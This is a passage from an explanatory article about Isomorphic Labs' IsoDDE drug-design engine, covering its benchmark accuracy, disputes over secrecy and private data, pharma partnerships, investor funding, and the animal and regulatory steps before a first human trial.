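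On a map of the search, the agent covered most of the region where molecules scored well, while a conventional screening library covered a small patch. Isomorphic also compared the agent's molecules with reference compounds from the scientific literature, which had taken human experts three to five years to develop. According to 新智元, the new molecules did extremely well in tests that measured the biological response at a range of concentrations.

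The laboratory comparison is much better evidence than the map. The map's scores probably came from IsoDDE's own predictive models. If so, the map mainly shows that the agent is good at finding molecules that score well on those models. A response curve comes from testing real molecules on proteins or cells, so it can show that a compound works and at what concentration, but not whether it is safe or how long it lasts in the body.

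The comparison between days and years is less fair than it looks, because the two to four days cover only the computer's search, while the experts' three to five years presumably included making and testing compounds. The experts had also published their results, so the agent's predictive models may have been trained on the same compounds its molecules were compared with. It would help to know how many of the agent's molecules the company made and how many failed. According to 新智元, the best molecules were still only starting points for further development. If the account is right, Isomorphic skipped a large part of the early search for Target D but still had work to do before it had a drug candidate.

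### What Isomorphic keeps secret

AlphaFold 3's developers described how it works in Nature in May 2024. Six months later they released the code and let academic researchers apply for the trained model. Isomorphic has published a technical report on IsoDDE, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), but it has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce", according to Scientific American. Jaderberg told the magazine that the models are "profoundly different" from other efforts. So IsoDDE may not use a table of relations or a diffusion model, although it would be surprising if the company had dropped everything that worked in AlphaFold 3.

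The training data are private too, but Jaderberg has said that the company generates "a lot of proprietary data" with other firms. He is also keen on synthetic data, which a computer produces, for instance by simulating how molecules move. Physics is well enough understood for this to work in chemistry. Simulating what a drug does in a living animal is much harder, and animal experiments produce too few results to make up for this. If Isomorphic's models have a weak point, it is likely to be predicting toxicity and how the whole body handles a drug.

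Isomorphic has disclosed even less about the design agents. Its November 2026 funding release mentions "powerful proprietary agents" that reason over biological systems, and 新智元 writes that IsoDDE includes "frontier reasoning models". These descriptions suggest something like the large language models behind chatbots, which could plan a search and interpret its results. Isomorphic may well also train its agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a score, but this is a guess. Jaderberg worked at DeepMind on programs that learned to play video games this way, and the method suits drug design because nobody knows the best molecule in advance but a predictive model can score any suggestion.

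### What chemists still do

In a November 2025 interview with Isomorphic Labs (2025), Jaderberg said that "push-button designs of molecules that would wow chemists" had become commonplace inside the company. Four months earlier, Colin Murdoch had spoken of designing a drug at the click of a button "one day". The two remarks are compatible if Jaderberg meant that the software can produce a promising molecule on request and Murdoch was talking about a finished medicine.

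People still do a lot of the work. They choose the target and write the specification, where mistakes are expensive because the software will search for a molecule that meets the wrong requirements. After the computation, "chemistry gets its turn", as Franca Klingler, a research scientist at the company, puts it on the Isomorphic Labs technology page. People decide which proposed molecules are worth making, partly based on whether a laboratory can make them at a reasonable cost. When a molecule fails, they have to work out whether the prediction was wrong, the experiment was faulty or they had misunderstood the biology.

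Isomorphic Labs' *Research Leader / Senior Research Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London* sought computational chemists to work on everything from selecting targets to nominating candidates. The company's *Research Leader / Senior Scientist (Medicinal Drug Design), Cambridge, MA* sought experienced medicinal chemists to "challenge and refine our algorithms". A chemist who has seen hundreds of compounds fail can often spot a molecule that scores well but would break down in the stomach, and can help the machine-learning team correct the model.

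## How accurate are its predictions?

On the hardest public tests, IsoDDE is far more accurate than AlphaFold 3, but it still gets about half or more of the cases wrong. Isomorphic ran the tests itself and described them in a technical report on 10 February 2026. Outsiders can't repeat them, because the company hasn't released the model.

Isomorphic Labs' announcement mostly gives ratios, such as "2.3x". Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press summary of the report, gives the underlying rates, which are more informative.

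### Unfamiliar proteins and drugs

A structure predictor may place a drug correctly because it has learned how molecules fit together, or because its training data included a nearly identical case. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to distinguish these two explanations. It contains 2,600 high-resolution structures of proteins with ligands, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). All come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures.

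The benchmark scores each structure from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembles anything in the archive before October 2021, when the training data for most of these models end. The score is high only if an older structure has both a similar pocket and a ligand that sits in it in a similar way. It then sorts the structures into bins by score. The imaginary lung cancer enzyme would probably fall in one of the easier bins, since researchers have measured many of its relatives with drugs inside. A drug for a pocket nobody has seen before would fall in the hardest bin, 0 to 20.

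To score a prediction, software lays the predicted protein over the measured one and calculates how far the ligand's atoms are from their true positions, as a root mean square distance (RMSD). A prediction usually counts as correct if this distance is under 2 ångströms (Å), and *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) uses the same threshold. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Some tests also require the ligand to touch the right parts of the protein.

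In the hardest bin, IsoDDE was right 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 23.3%. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 at the South Korean university KAIST on 90 low-similarity ligands from the same benchmark, and it was right 28.9% of the time. With so few ligands, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the two results for AlphaFold 3 are compatible. Against the KAIST figure, IsoDDE was right 1.7 times as often as AlphaFold 3 instead of 2.1 times, which is still a large improvement on the cases where drug designers most need help.

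Averages over the whole benchmark don't show how hard these cases are. *Pearl* (2025), a paper on a closed rival model from the American company Genesis Molecular AI, gives AlphaFold 3 a success rate of 74.4% across all the structures, about three times its rate in the hardest bin, and gives Pearl 85.2%. The paper counts the best of five predictions for each structure, which overstates any model's accuracy in practice because a chemist with a new molecule doesn't know which of the five is best. It gives no rate for the hardest bin, so it can't show whether Pearl or IsoDDE is better on unfamiliar pockets.

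A 50% success rate is much more useful if chemists can tell which predictions to trust. The confidence scores of public models are not very good at showing this. *Pyrite* (2026), from a team with its own proprietary model, tested Boltz-2 and two newer public models, Protenix and ESMFold2. When each model produced several positions for the same ligand, its confidence score was barely better than chance at picking the best one. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy* reports that a prediction is more trustworthy when a model's repeated runs agree. Isomorphic's announcement has no figures on how well IsoDDE's confidence scores separate good predictions from bad ones.

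### Antibodies, and why 19.8 times is misleading

Isomorphic tested its antibody predictions on 334 structures of an antibody attached to its target, chosen because they differ from those in the training data. It scored the predictions with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many of the true contacts a prediction reproduces and how far it misplaces the molecules. Researchers usually call a score above 0.23 acceptable and one above 0.8 high quality. The company also checked the predicted shape of the CDR-H3 loop.

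| Measure | IsoDDE | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-2 | IsoDDE relative to Boltz-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interface, DockQ above 0.8 | 39% | 17% | 2% | 19.8 times |
| CDR-H3 loop within 2 Å | 70% | 58% | 43% | 1.6 times |

The ratio of 19.8 is correct, but it is large mostly because Boltz-2 got so few structures right. IsoDDE got about 130 of the 334 right and Boltz-2 about 7. With the same IsoDDE result, the ratio would have dropped to 13 if Boltz-2 had got three more right, and risen above 30 if it had got three fewer. When one score is this close to zero, the ratio is very sensitive to luck and to where the testers set the threshold. On the loop, where Boltz-2 does reasonably well, the ratio is only 1.6.

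Small denominators distort differences in percentage points less than they distort ratios. IsoDDE leads Boltz-2 by 37 points and AlphaFold 3 by 22. The comparison with AlphaFold 3 matters more because AlphaFold 3 was the stronger of the two older models. IsoDDE reached the high-quality mark 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3, an impressive ratio that isn't inflated by a tiny denominator. Even so, IsoDDE missed that mark on 61% of the structures.

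IsoDDE's predictions are more accurate when it uses more computing. When Isomorphic ran it from 1,000 random starting points per structure, it reached high quality on 59% of the interfaces and got 84% of the loops right. A company designing one antibody drug could easily do that for its most important molecules, but not for millions of candidates.

### How tightly a drug binds

The affinity tests measure the correlation between predicted and measured binding. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise and fall together.

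| Test | IsoDDE | Best comparison reported |
|---|---|---|
| FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 (FEP+) |
| OpenFE | 0.73 | 0.72 (FEP+) |
| CASP16 | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) |

FEP+ is a commercial program for free energy perturbation. The FEP+ 4 test covers four well-studied proteins, and OpenFE is a larger set from an open-source project for the same kind of calculation. According to Aigazine, Isomorphic's chart also includes other physics methods, such as absolute binding free energy calculations, which estimate one molecule's affinity directly instead of comparing two molecules. IsoDDE's results are more impressive because, unlike the physics programs, it didn't start from crystal structures.

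Isomorphic says that IsoDDE "can surpass" physics-based methods. It does so on FEP+ 4, but only matches them on OpenFE. The lead on FEP+ 4 is also uncertain because the figures are averages over only four proteins. An improvement of 0.28 on one protein and none on the others would produce the same lead.

CASP16 was the 2024 round of a contest held every two years to assess the state of the art in computational structural biology, according to the organisers' paper, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025). Contestants submit their predictions before they see the measured answers. Isomorphic published its score of 0.75 more than a year after that round ended, so the score didn't come under the same conditions as the 0.65 it beat.

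Chemists published many of the affinities in these tests years ago, so IsoDDE's training data may well have included similar compounds, which would give it an advantage over a simulation. Isomorphic checked for this by grouping the test compounds by their chemical similarity to known ones, and Clinical Laboratory International reports that accuracy held up in the low-similarity group. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, though only the company knows exactly what was in the training data.

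Correlation doesn't detect consistent errors. If a model predicted that every drug binds ten times more tightly than it does, its correlation (on the logarithmic scale that chemists use) could still be perfect. Correlation also depends on how varied the compounds are. A predictor with a typical error of 1 kcal/mol would have a correlation of about 0.86 on compounds whose binding energies have a standard deviation of 1.7 kcal/mol, but about 0.57 on closely related compounds with a standard deviation of 0.7. Late in a project, chemists are mostly choosing between closely related compounds, so a high correlation on a varied set is a less reliable guide to how useful the model would be at that stage.

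Physics methods have also improved since February. In *LAO+*, Ansari, Hédin and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.87 and a typical error of 0.83 kcal/mol, or about a factor of four in affinity, on 28 protein–ligand pairs. Their method reached its answer up to 36 times faster than an earlier version. The test set is different and small, so these results don't show that physics methods are the most accurate again.

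### Finding pockets, and the cereblon test

Isomorphic also tested how well IsoDDE finds the parts of a protein that line a pocket. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds the true pocket without marking much else. A perfect score is 1. IsoDDE scored 0.75 on proteins from after its training period. P2Rank, a widely used free program, scored 0.51, and random guessing would score 0.16, according to Aigazine.

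Cryptic pockets were much harder to predict. IsoDDE scored 0.17 on them and P2Rank scored 0.10. Random guessing would probably also score lower on this group, because there are fewer correct answers, so IsoDDE's predictions may still be useful. But at a score of 0.17, most of what it marks is wrong.

In the company's best-known example, IsoDDE identified the cryptic pocket in cereblon that Dippon and colleagues had already found by experiment. Adrian Stecuła of Isomorphic told IEEE Spectrum that the Dippon paper came out in January 2026 and that the pocket "had never been disclosed before". If so, IsoDDE could not have copied the answer from public training data, though the company already knew the answer when it ran the test.

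When Isomorphic added the ligands, the model placed lenalidomide, a cancer drug that binds in cereblon's classic pocket, with an error of 0.12 Å, and SB-405483, which binds in the new one, with an error of 0.33 Å. Both errors are tiny, but the lenalidomide result isn't surprising, because the archive has contained structures of that drug in that pocket for years. The SB-405483 result is much stronger evidence that the model can predict something new. It shows that IsoDDE can predict a cryptic pocket almost exactly, although the score of 0.17 suggests that it usually doesn't.

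Isomorphic gives another example from the hardest group in Runs N' Poses. It involves NKG2D, an immune-cell receptor made of two identical halves, and a drug-like molecule that opens a pocket where the halves meet. IsoDDE predicted the structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 did not.

### Do these models learn physics or remember examples?

The models seem to partly memorise their training data and partly learn the physics of binding. AlphaFold 3 got about a quarter of its predictions right for the least familiar pockets, whereas it would have got almost none right by memorisation alone. But its accuracy wouldn't fall so steeply as pockets become less familiar if it had learned the physics of binding in general.

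Lepikhov and colleagues tested eight machine-learning models on 210 enzymes, each with the molecule it normally converts into another. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, reports that models such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 were excellent at finding the active site, where the reaction happens, but placed the molecule within 2 Å of its correct position less than 10% of the time. Enzymes usually convert these molecules too quickly for anyone to measure a structure, so the models have few examples to learn from. The result fits the idea that the models recognise familiar pockets better than they predict what happens inside them. It may also partly reflect how hard it is to establish the correct position of a molecule that stays so briefly.

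Learned models can also produce shapes that break the rules of chemistry. *Physics-informed deep learning*, a review of the field by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes this as a weakness of purely learned methods and favours building physical laws into the models. The problem can be at least partly fixed, although a physically plausible structure can still be wrong. Pearl's success rate on Runs N' Poses fell by only 0.7 points when its developers excluded physically implausible structures.

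IsoDDE's 50% in the hardest bin suggests that it depends less on familiar examples than AlphaFold 3 does. Nobody outside the company has published a test of IsoDDE on new structures, so this inference relies on Isomorphic's own results.

### What rival models had reached by late 2026

FoldBench, another public benchmark, allows a rough comparison with later models. It counts an antibody prediction as a success if its DockQ score is at least 0.23, a much easier standard than the 0.8 required in Isomorphic's antibody test.

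| Model | Tested by | Antibody and target | Protein and ligand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Isomorphic | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Jang and colleagues | 52.4% | 61.2% |
| Protenix | Jang and colleagues | 47.7% | 62.7% |
| ESMFold2 | Jang and colleagues | 52.4% | 64.3% |
| OpenDDE | Jang and colleagues | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| Best combination of models | Jang and colleagues | 68.2% | 67.7% |

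The combinations in the last row come from SoupFold, a method that converts several models' internal tables to a common form and averages them before producing a structure. It worked best with OpenDDE as the main model for antibodies and ESMFold2 for ligands. Both results are about eight points below IsoDDE's. In the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, the best combination reached 28.9%, no better than AlphaFold 3 on its own.

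OpenDDE is the most direct attempt to catch up with IsoDDE. Aureka AI Research released it in July 2026 with its code and trained model, and *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes its accuracy as "IsoDDE-level". It scored 70.0% on the antibody part of FoldBench in Aureka's own tests, but 59.4% in the KAIST group's. The two groups may have used different settings or a different number of attempts. By either figure, OpenDDE is the strongest open model on antibodies but is still behind IsoDDE, and Aureka's paper mentions a remaining gap.

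OpenDDE does worse than AlphaFold 3 on small molecules. Its developers concentrated on proteins and antibodies, and they found that performance on those was largely unrelated to performance on small molecules. This is mild evidence against the models learning a single general physics, since more accurate physics should improve both. No open model in these tests came close to IsoDDE on small molecules, which make up much of Isomorphic's work.

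Some of the gap may be easy to close. On a set of antibody structures released in 2026, OpenDDE's top-ranked prediction was acceptable 66.4% of the time, but at least one of its predictions was acceptable 80.1% of the time. A better way to choose among the predictions would capture much of that difference, even if the predictions didn't improve.

### The dispute over secrecy and data

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was especially impressed by its results on molecules very different from the training data, and thought the company must have done "something pretty novel" to get them. He also complained that "we know nothing of the details".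 His praise carries some weight because Isomorphic is in a sense his competitor, but he had not used the model and was judging only its published results.

Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, questioned where the improvement came from. Drug companies have measured many structures of proteins bound to candidate drugs and never published them. Del Alamo pointed out that Isomorphic had worked hard to form partnerships with drug companies, which could give it access to their private structures, and that outsiders can't tell how much such data helped.

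Private training data could also make the hardest bin of Runs N' Poses easier for IsoDDE than it appears, because the benchmark measures only how much a test structure resembles older public ones. If IsoDDE had trained on a partner's unpublished structure of the same pocket, the benchmark would still classify the case as unfamiliar. Isomorphic describes the structures in this bin as the "most dissimilar to the training set", which would be true only if any private data in that set contained nothing similar.

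Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2 and now leads the non-profit company Boltz, doubts that private data were essential. He based this on his own team's improvements and said that there was still a lot to gain from public data. OpenDDE's progress on antibodies supports his view. Its developers trained it on public resources, with measured structures only up to September 2021, and closed much of the gap with IsoDDE by using a larger network and far more computing. His view has no similar support on small molecules, where the open models remain far behind.

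Jaderberg attributed the results to "a combination of compute, data [and] algorithms". He also said that the company has other versions of IsoDDE that use different data sources, including versions for work with its partners. This suggests that the tested version didn't use the partners' data, but it doesn't show that all its training data were public. His colleague Michael Schaarschmidt described the company's data strategy as a mix of public data, synthetic data and data that it tries to license. Neither said which of these the tested version used.

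Isomorphic could answer most of this without revealing its methods by letting an independent group test IsoDDE on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and by disclosing whether its training data included anything similar. The CASP contest already offers roughly this kind of test.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these tests start with a molecule already known to bind. Finding such a molecule can be hard. In CACHE, a series of public contests, laboratories make and test molecules that computational teams choose. In the fourth contest, 23 teams picked 1,688 compounds that they hoped would bind to CBLB, a protein that is a possible target for cancer drugs. Only one team found a clearly new type of molecule with strong experimental support. The teams used many kinds of software, but IsoDDE wasn't among the entries, so the result reflects the difficulty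 of the task rather than Isomorphic's ability. 新智元 writes that laboratory tests of Isomorphic's own molecules confirmed new mechanisms and previously unknown pockets, but gives no comparable figure.

None of the published tests measures toxicity or how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. The imaginary lung cancer pill could bind its enzyme exactly as predicted and also block a protein that keeps the heart beating regularly. Stecuła told IEEE Spectrum that Isomorphic is working on other, undisclosed predictions, so it may have good models for some of these properties. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs said IsoDDE's models "push predictions towards experimental accuracy", without giving new figures in that passage.

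Benefit to patients is further still from anything in the report, because every benchmark here takes the choice of target as given.

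## Which drugs is it working on, and who is paying?

Isomorphic has not named any of its drugs, the proteins they act on or the particular diseases they are meant to treat. Investors are paying for most of the work. They had put in $7.7 billion by November 2026, while drug companies have disclosed upfront payments totaling $82.5 million.

### The drugs

Hassabis said in November 2026 that the company had more than 20 programmes under way, according to Dina. A programme is a project against one target, and an early one may not have produced a molecule worth testing in animals, so this doesn't mean 20 drugs. It's also unclear whether he was counting projects for partners. If he was, ten or more of the programmes could belong to Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson.

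Isomorphic's own programmes are "primarily focused in oncology and immunology", according to its March 2025 funding release (Isomorphic Labs, 2025), and the company planned to test the cancer drugs in people first. The first drug tested is probably a small molecule, since Hassabis spoke in November 2026 of using new money to move beyond small molecules. The company says on its home page that its "lead internal programs" are advancing towards the clinic, and the plural suggests that more than one is fairly well along.

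In its November funding release, Isomorphic Labs reported "positive preclinical results" in both fields and in work with partners, but gave no data. For the imaginary lung cancer pill, a positive result could mean that it killed tumour cells in a dish, that it shrank tumours in mice, or that animals tolerated a high dose for a month. Only the last would suggest that a human trial was close. MoveTheNeedle.news noted that the company also didn't say in the release which candidate would go first.

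Rebecca Paul, who works on medicinal drug design at Isomorphic Labs, says in the company's *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* that some targets have had "exceptional scientists working on them for 10 years or more". So at least some of the targets are well-known proteins that chemists have struggled to drug. That would suit a company whose main strength is designing molecules, but the remark appears on a page about partnerships and may not apply to Isomorphic's own projects.

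This much secrecy is common at private drug companies, which don't want rivals to copy their targets. The first details often come from patents and conference abstracts. Companies usually apply for a patent on a molecule before they test it in people, and patent offices publish most applications after 18 months. But a company may list hundreds of related structures in an application without identifying the lead. Abstracts for cancer conferences are often more helpful, because companies use them to announce a drug's target and its results in animals.

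### The partnerships

Four large drug companies have hired Isomorphic to design molecules for them.

| Partner | Announced | Scope | Upfront payment | Possible milestone payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules, several targets | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion |
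| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Small molecules and biologics, several targets | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| MSD | November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Lilly was the first partner. According to the announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2024), Lilly would pay royalties of up to "low double digits" (a little over 10% of sales) on any drug that reaches the market, in addition to the payments in the table. Neither company has said how many targets the deal covers.

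Novartis signed on the same day, on similar terms, and also agreed to pay some of the research costs, according to a separate release from Isomorphic Labs (2024). Thirteen months later, it expanded the deal by up to three programmes "on the same financial terms" (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). The expansion is better evidence than the original deal that the technology is useful, because by then Novartis had seen a year of Isomorphic's work. Fiona Marshall, Novartis's president of biomedical research, said the teams had explored kinds of molecules that traditional methods couldn't reach, but she didn't say whether any had become a drug candidate.

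The Johnson & Johnson deal is broader. Isomorphic's design software can handle antibodies, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues, according to the release from Isomorphic Labs (2026). A molecular glue is a small molecule that makes two proteins stick together, as thalidomide does with cereblon and certain other proteins. Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and develops the programmes further. The release doesn't mention money.

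MSD, which trades as Merck in the United States, joined on 19 November 2026, two days after Isomorphic announced its $5 billion funding round. MSD will supply data for Isomorphic's software and handle animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Isomorphic gets an upfront payment, possible milestone payments and royalties. It can also pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties, an option that the announcements of the three earlier deals don't mention.

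MSD has an obvious reason to look for new cancer drugs. Its immunotherapy Keytruda, which brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, will eventually lose patent protection, as Robinson points out. But MSD already has more than 15 other cancer drugs in development, so one research project with Isomorphic is a modest investment.

### Why the headline value says little

Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis* reported that the two deals included $83 million upfront, less than 3% of their potential value, and $2.9 billion in milestones. Isomorphic Labs (2024) described the deals as potentially worth "nearly $3 billion", but when Johnson & Johnson signed up two years later, pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt* wrongly reported that Lilly and Novartis had "pledged" almost that much.

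A milestone payment is due only when a project reaches an agreed point, such as the start of a trial or a certain level of sales. The largest payments usually come last, after most drugs have failed. Novartis's maximum of $1.2 billion averages $400 million for each of the first three targets. The companies haven't published the payment schedule, but an invented one can show how little of that Isomorphic should expect to receive. This example assumes that one project in three reaches human trials, that drugs then move through the phases at the FDA's general rates, and that a third of approved drugs sell well enough to earn the final payment.

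| Milestone for one target | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 starts | $10 million | 33% | $3.3 million |
| Phase 2 starts | $20 million | 23% | $4.7 million |
| Phase 3 starts | $40 million | 7.7% | $3.1 million |
| Approval | $100 million | 2.1% | $2.1 million |
| High sales | $230 million | 0.7% | $1.6 million |
| Total | $400 million | | $14.8 million |

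On these assumptions, the $1.2 billion is worth about $44 million on average, not much more than the $37.5 million Novartis paid at the start. The biggest payments would arrive a decade or more later, which lowers their value today and brings the average down further. A different payment schedule would change the numbers, but the average would stay far below $1.2 billion unless most of the money came early.

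Better drugs would make the contract more valuable. If every molecule that entered Phase 1 were approved, the average would rise to about $82 million per target. That is still a fifth of the maximum, because in this example most projects never reach a trial and most approved drugs don't sell well enough.

The headline figure can also be too low, because it leaves out royalties. At a 10% royalty, a drug with sales of $1 billion a year for ten years would earn Isomorphic $1 billion in royalties, more than twice the milestones for that target. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what Isomorphic will earn, whether its drugs fail or succeed. The upfront payments are a better guide to what Lilly and Novartis thought the work was worth in 2024. Novartis paid $12.5 million per target, a substantial sum but a small risk for a company of its size.

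### The investors

Isomorphic has raised money from outside investors three times.

| Date | Amount | Led by | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz and all the investors above |

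Alphabet has invested directly and through its own investment funds, GV and CapitalG. Some of the rest is state money. MGX is a state-backed technology investor in Abu Dhabi, Temasek belongs to the government of Singapore, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund invests for the British government. The releases don't list the amount each investor put in.

Jensen reports that the two rounds in 2026 were the largest in biotech that year. Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its valuation in the latest round, but according to Dina, Bloomberg reported a figure of about $50 billion during the talks. At that valuation, $5 billion would buy roughly a tenth of the company.

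Isomorphic's stated uses for the money are broad. In March 2025 it said it would improve its AI, hire, and take its own programmes "into the clinic". In May 2026 it promised to move programmes "towards the clinic", a slightly more cautious phrase, and to hire clinical staff alongside AI researchers, engineers and drug designers. In November it added models of disease biology and "translational and clinical development infrastructure" to the list. Translational work connects laboratory results to patients, for instance by finding a blood test that shows whether a drug is reaching its target.

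None of the releases specifies how much of the money is for AI and how much is for trials. A Phase 1 cancer trial usually costs millions or tens of millions of dollars, so the company could pay for its first few with a small part of the latest funding round. It evidently has much larger plans, since Hassabis has spoken of a platform for hundreds of drugs a year.

The investment is some evidence that the preclinical results are good, because investors would normally ask to see them before putting in billions. But the evidence is limited, because Greenoaks and Sequoia were also buying a share of a well-known AI company run by a Nobel laureate. They can make a profit if later investors pay a higher price, even if no drug has been approved by then. In the November release, Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia mentions a "growing portfolio of drug candidates" but doesn't say how many there are.

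### Hiring for trials

The clearest sign that Isomorphic Labs is preparing for trials is that it appointed Ben Wolf as chief medical officer in June 2025. Wolf trained in internal medicine and medical oncology and has nearly 20 years of industry experience, according to Isomorphic Labs (2025). At Blueprint Medicines, he led work on several kinase inhibitors through to approval, including Ayvakit and Gavreto. These drugs block kinases, the enzyme family that includes the imaginary pill's target. Gavreto treats lung cancers with a particular genetic change.

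Wolf's work on kinases is only weak evidence that Isomorphic's first drug is a kinase inhibitor, because many cancer specialists have worked on them. His career fits better with the more general idea that the first trial will test a targeted drug in patients whose tumours have a certain mutation. Doctors can sometimes see signs that such a drug is working even in quite a small trial. Wolf told Isomorphic Labs that throughout his career he had tried to get the first evidence that a drug works in people "as rapidly as possible".

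Wolf is building his team at the company's Massachusetts office. In the same interview, he said he had worked on trials with nearby hospitals, including Mass General and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. The company also has clinical operations staff, who set up trial sites and keep studies running. It hasn't said how many people work on trials, so it's hard to tell whether the team could run several studies or is still preparing for its first.

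### Does the plan to license drugs out still hold?

In July 2025, Isomorphic planned to license out its own drugs after early trials, Nolan reported. This is riskier than the partnerships, because Isomorphic would lose its own money if a drug failed. But a drug with promising results in patients is worth far more than a plan to design one, so Isomorphic could expect a much larger upfront payment than Novartis's $12.5 million per target. It would also avoid paying for Phase 3, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars per drug.

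The company has neither repeated nor withdrawn the plan in its funding releases since then. Murdoch has left the presidency, and Isomorphic has raised another $7.1 billion, so it could now afford to take a few drugs further by itself. Its option to share development costs with MSD suggests that it wants a larger part of the profits from later stages. The November release also calls the clinical infrastructure "scalable", which suggests that the team is meant to run more than a handful of small studies.

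Even so, Isomorphic will probably still license out most of its drugs. With more than 20 programmes, it would soon run out of money if it paid for every late-stage trial, and it hasn't mentioned building factories or a sales force in any of its funding releases. It may keep one or two of the most promising cancer drugs, since a drug for a small group of patients with a particular mutation needs smaller trials and fewer salespeople than a drug for a common disease.

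## What has to happen before the first person is dosed?

A team that has chosen a cancer drug candidate usually needs another 12 to 18 months before a patient can take it. In that time, the team has to make the drug to the standard required for human use, test it in animals, get approval from a regulator and an ethics committee, and set up trial sites at hospitals. Design software like IsoDDE does little to speed up most of these steps. It would help most at this stage by producing a molecule that doesn't fail in animal tests.

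The times below are rough estimates for a small molecule such as the imaginary lung cancer pill. Several steps overlap, so the whole process takes less time than the individual steps added together.

| Step | Typical time | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Making the drug to clinical standard | 6 to 12 months | Finding a shorter recipe |
| Short animal studies to find a dose range | 2 to 3 months | Dropping toxic candidates before this point |
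| Main animal safety studies | 4 to 6 months | Examining tissue and writing reports, but not the dosing |
| Studies of absorption and clearance | 2 to 4 months, alongside the above | Predicting human blood levels |
| Writing the trial application | 1 to 2 months | Much of the drafting |
| Regulatory and ethics review | 1 to 2 months | Very little on the company's side |
| Opening the first hospitals | 2 to 4 months | Choosing hospitals and drafting contracts |

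### Making the drug

A chemist may make only a few milligrams of a compound for early laboratory tests. The main animal studies of the imaginary pill would use tens of grams, and 30 patients taking 240 milligrams a day for three months would need about 650 grams more. A recipe that works in a small flask may be dangerous or wasteful at that scale, so chemists often have to redesign it.

Drugs for people also have to meet Good Manufacturing Practice, a set of rules on equipment, record-keeping and testing. The manufacturer measures the impurities in each batch because they could cause harm of their own. The drug given to animals should closely match the drug given to patients, according to the FDA's *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010). Otherwise patients might swallow an impurity that was never tested in animals. The team also stores samples for months to see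 whether they break down, but it can usually start the trial before those checks finish.

S9 is the main guideline on what a cancer drug needs before human trials. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote it through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It applies to drugs for people with advanced cancer who have few other options. The first patients to take an Isomorphic drug will probably fit that description.

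### Testing it in animals

Under S9, a team normally tests a small molecule in one rodent species and one non-rodent, often rats and dogs. Testing in two species is safer because rats may quickly break down a drug that lingers in dogs and people. The team also needs some early evidence that the drug acts against tumours, though not necessarily the type the trial will treat.

Researchers first run small studies to find the range between a dose that does very little and one that causes serious harm. In the main studies, technicians give groups of animals different doses and compare them with untreated animals. Each group of dogs usually has at least three males and three females, plus two more of each sex if the team wants to see whether the dogs recover after dosing stops. The technicians monitor the animals' blood and heart rhythm, and pathologists later examine the organs for damage.

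How long the animals are dosed depends on how often patients will take the drug. For a daily pill, the animals typically get it every day for four weeks. For a drug that patients receive once every three or four weeks, a single dose may be enough. AI can't shorten the dosing period. Four weeks of dosing and the FDA's 30-day review mean that a daily pill would need about two months to reach patients even if every other step were instant. The British government hopes to use AI to get drugs ready for trials within 100 days by 2030, as Isomorphic Labs noted in written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. Four weeks of dosing would take up more than a quarter of that time.

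A cancer drug needs fewer tests before its first trial than most other drugs do. The team can postpone studies of DNA damage and harm to a fetus until it applies to sell the drug. It also doesn't have to find a dose with no ill effects. If the drug is only for advanced cancer, the team never has to test whether it causes new cancers in the long run. Many people with advanced cancer have only months to live, so a two-year study of whether a drug causes tumours would delay treatment to rule out a risk that few of them would live long enough to face.

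### How the body handles the drug

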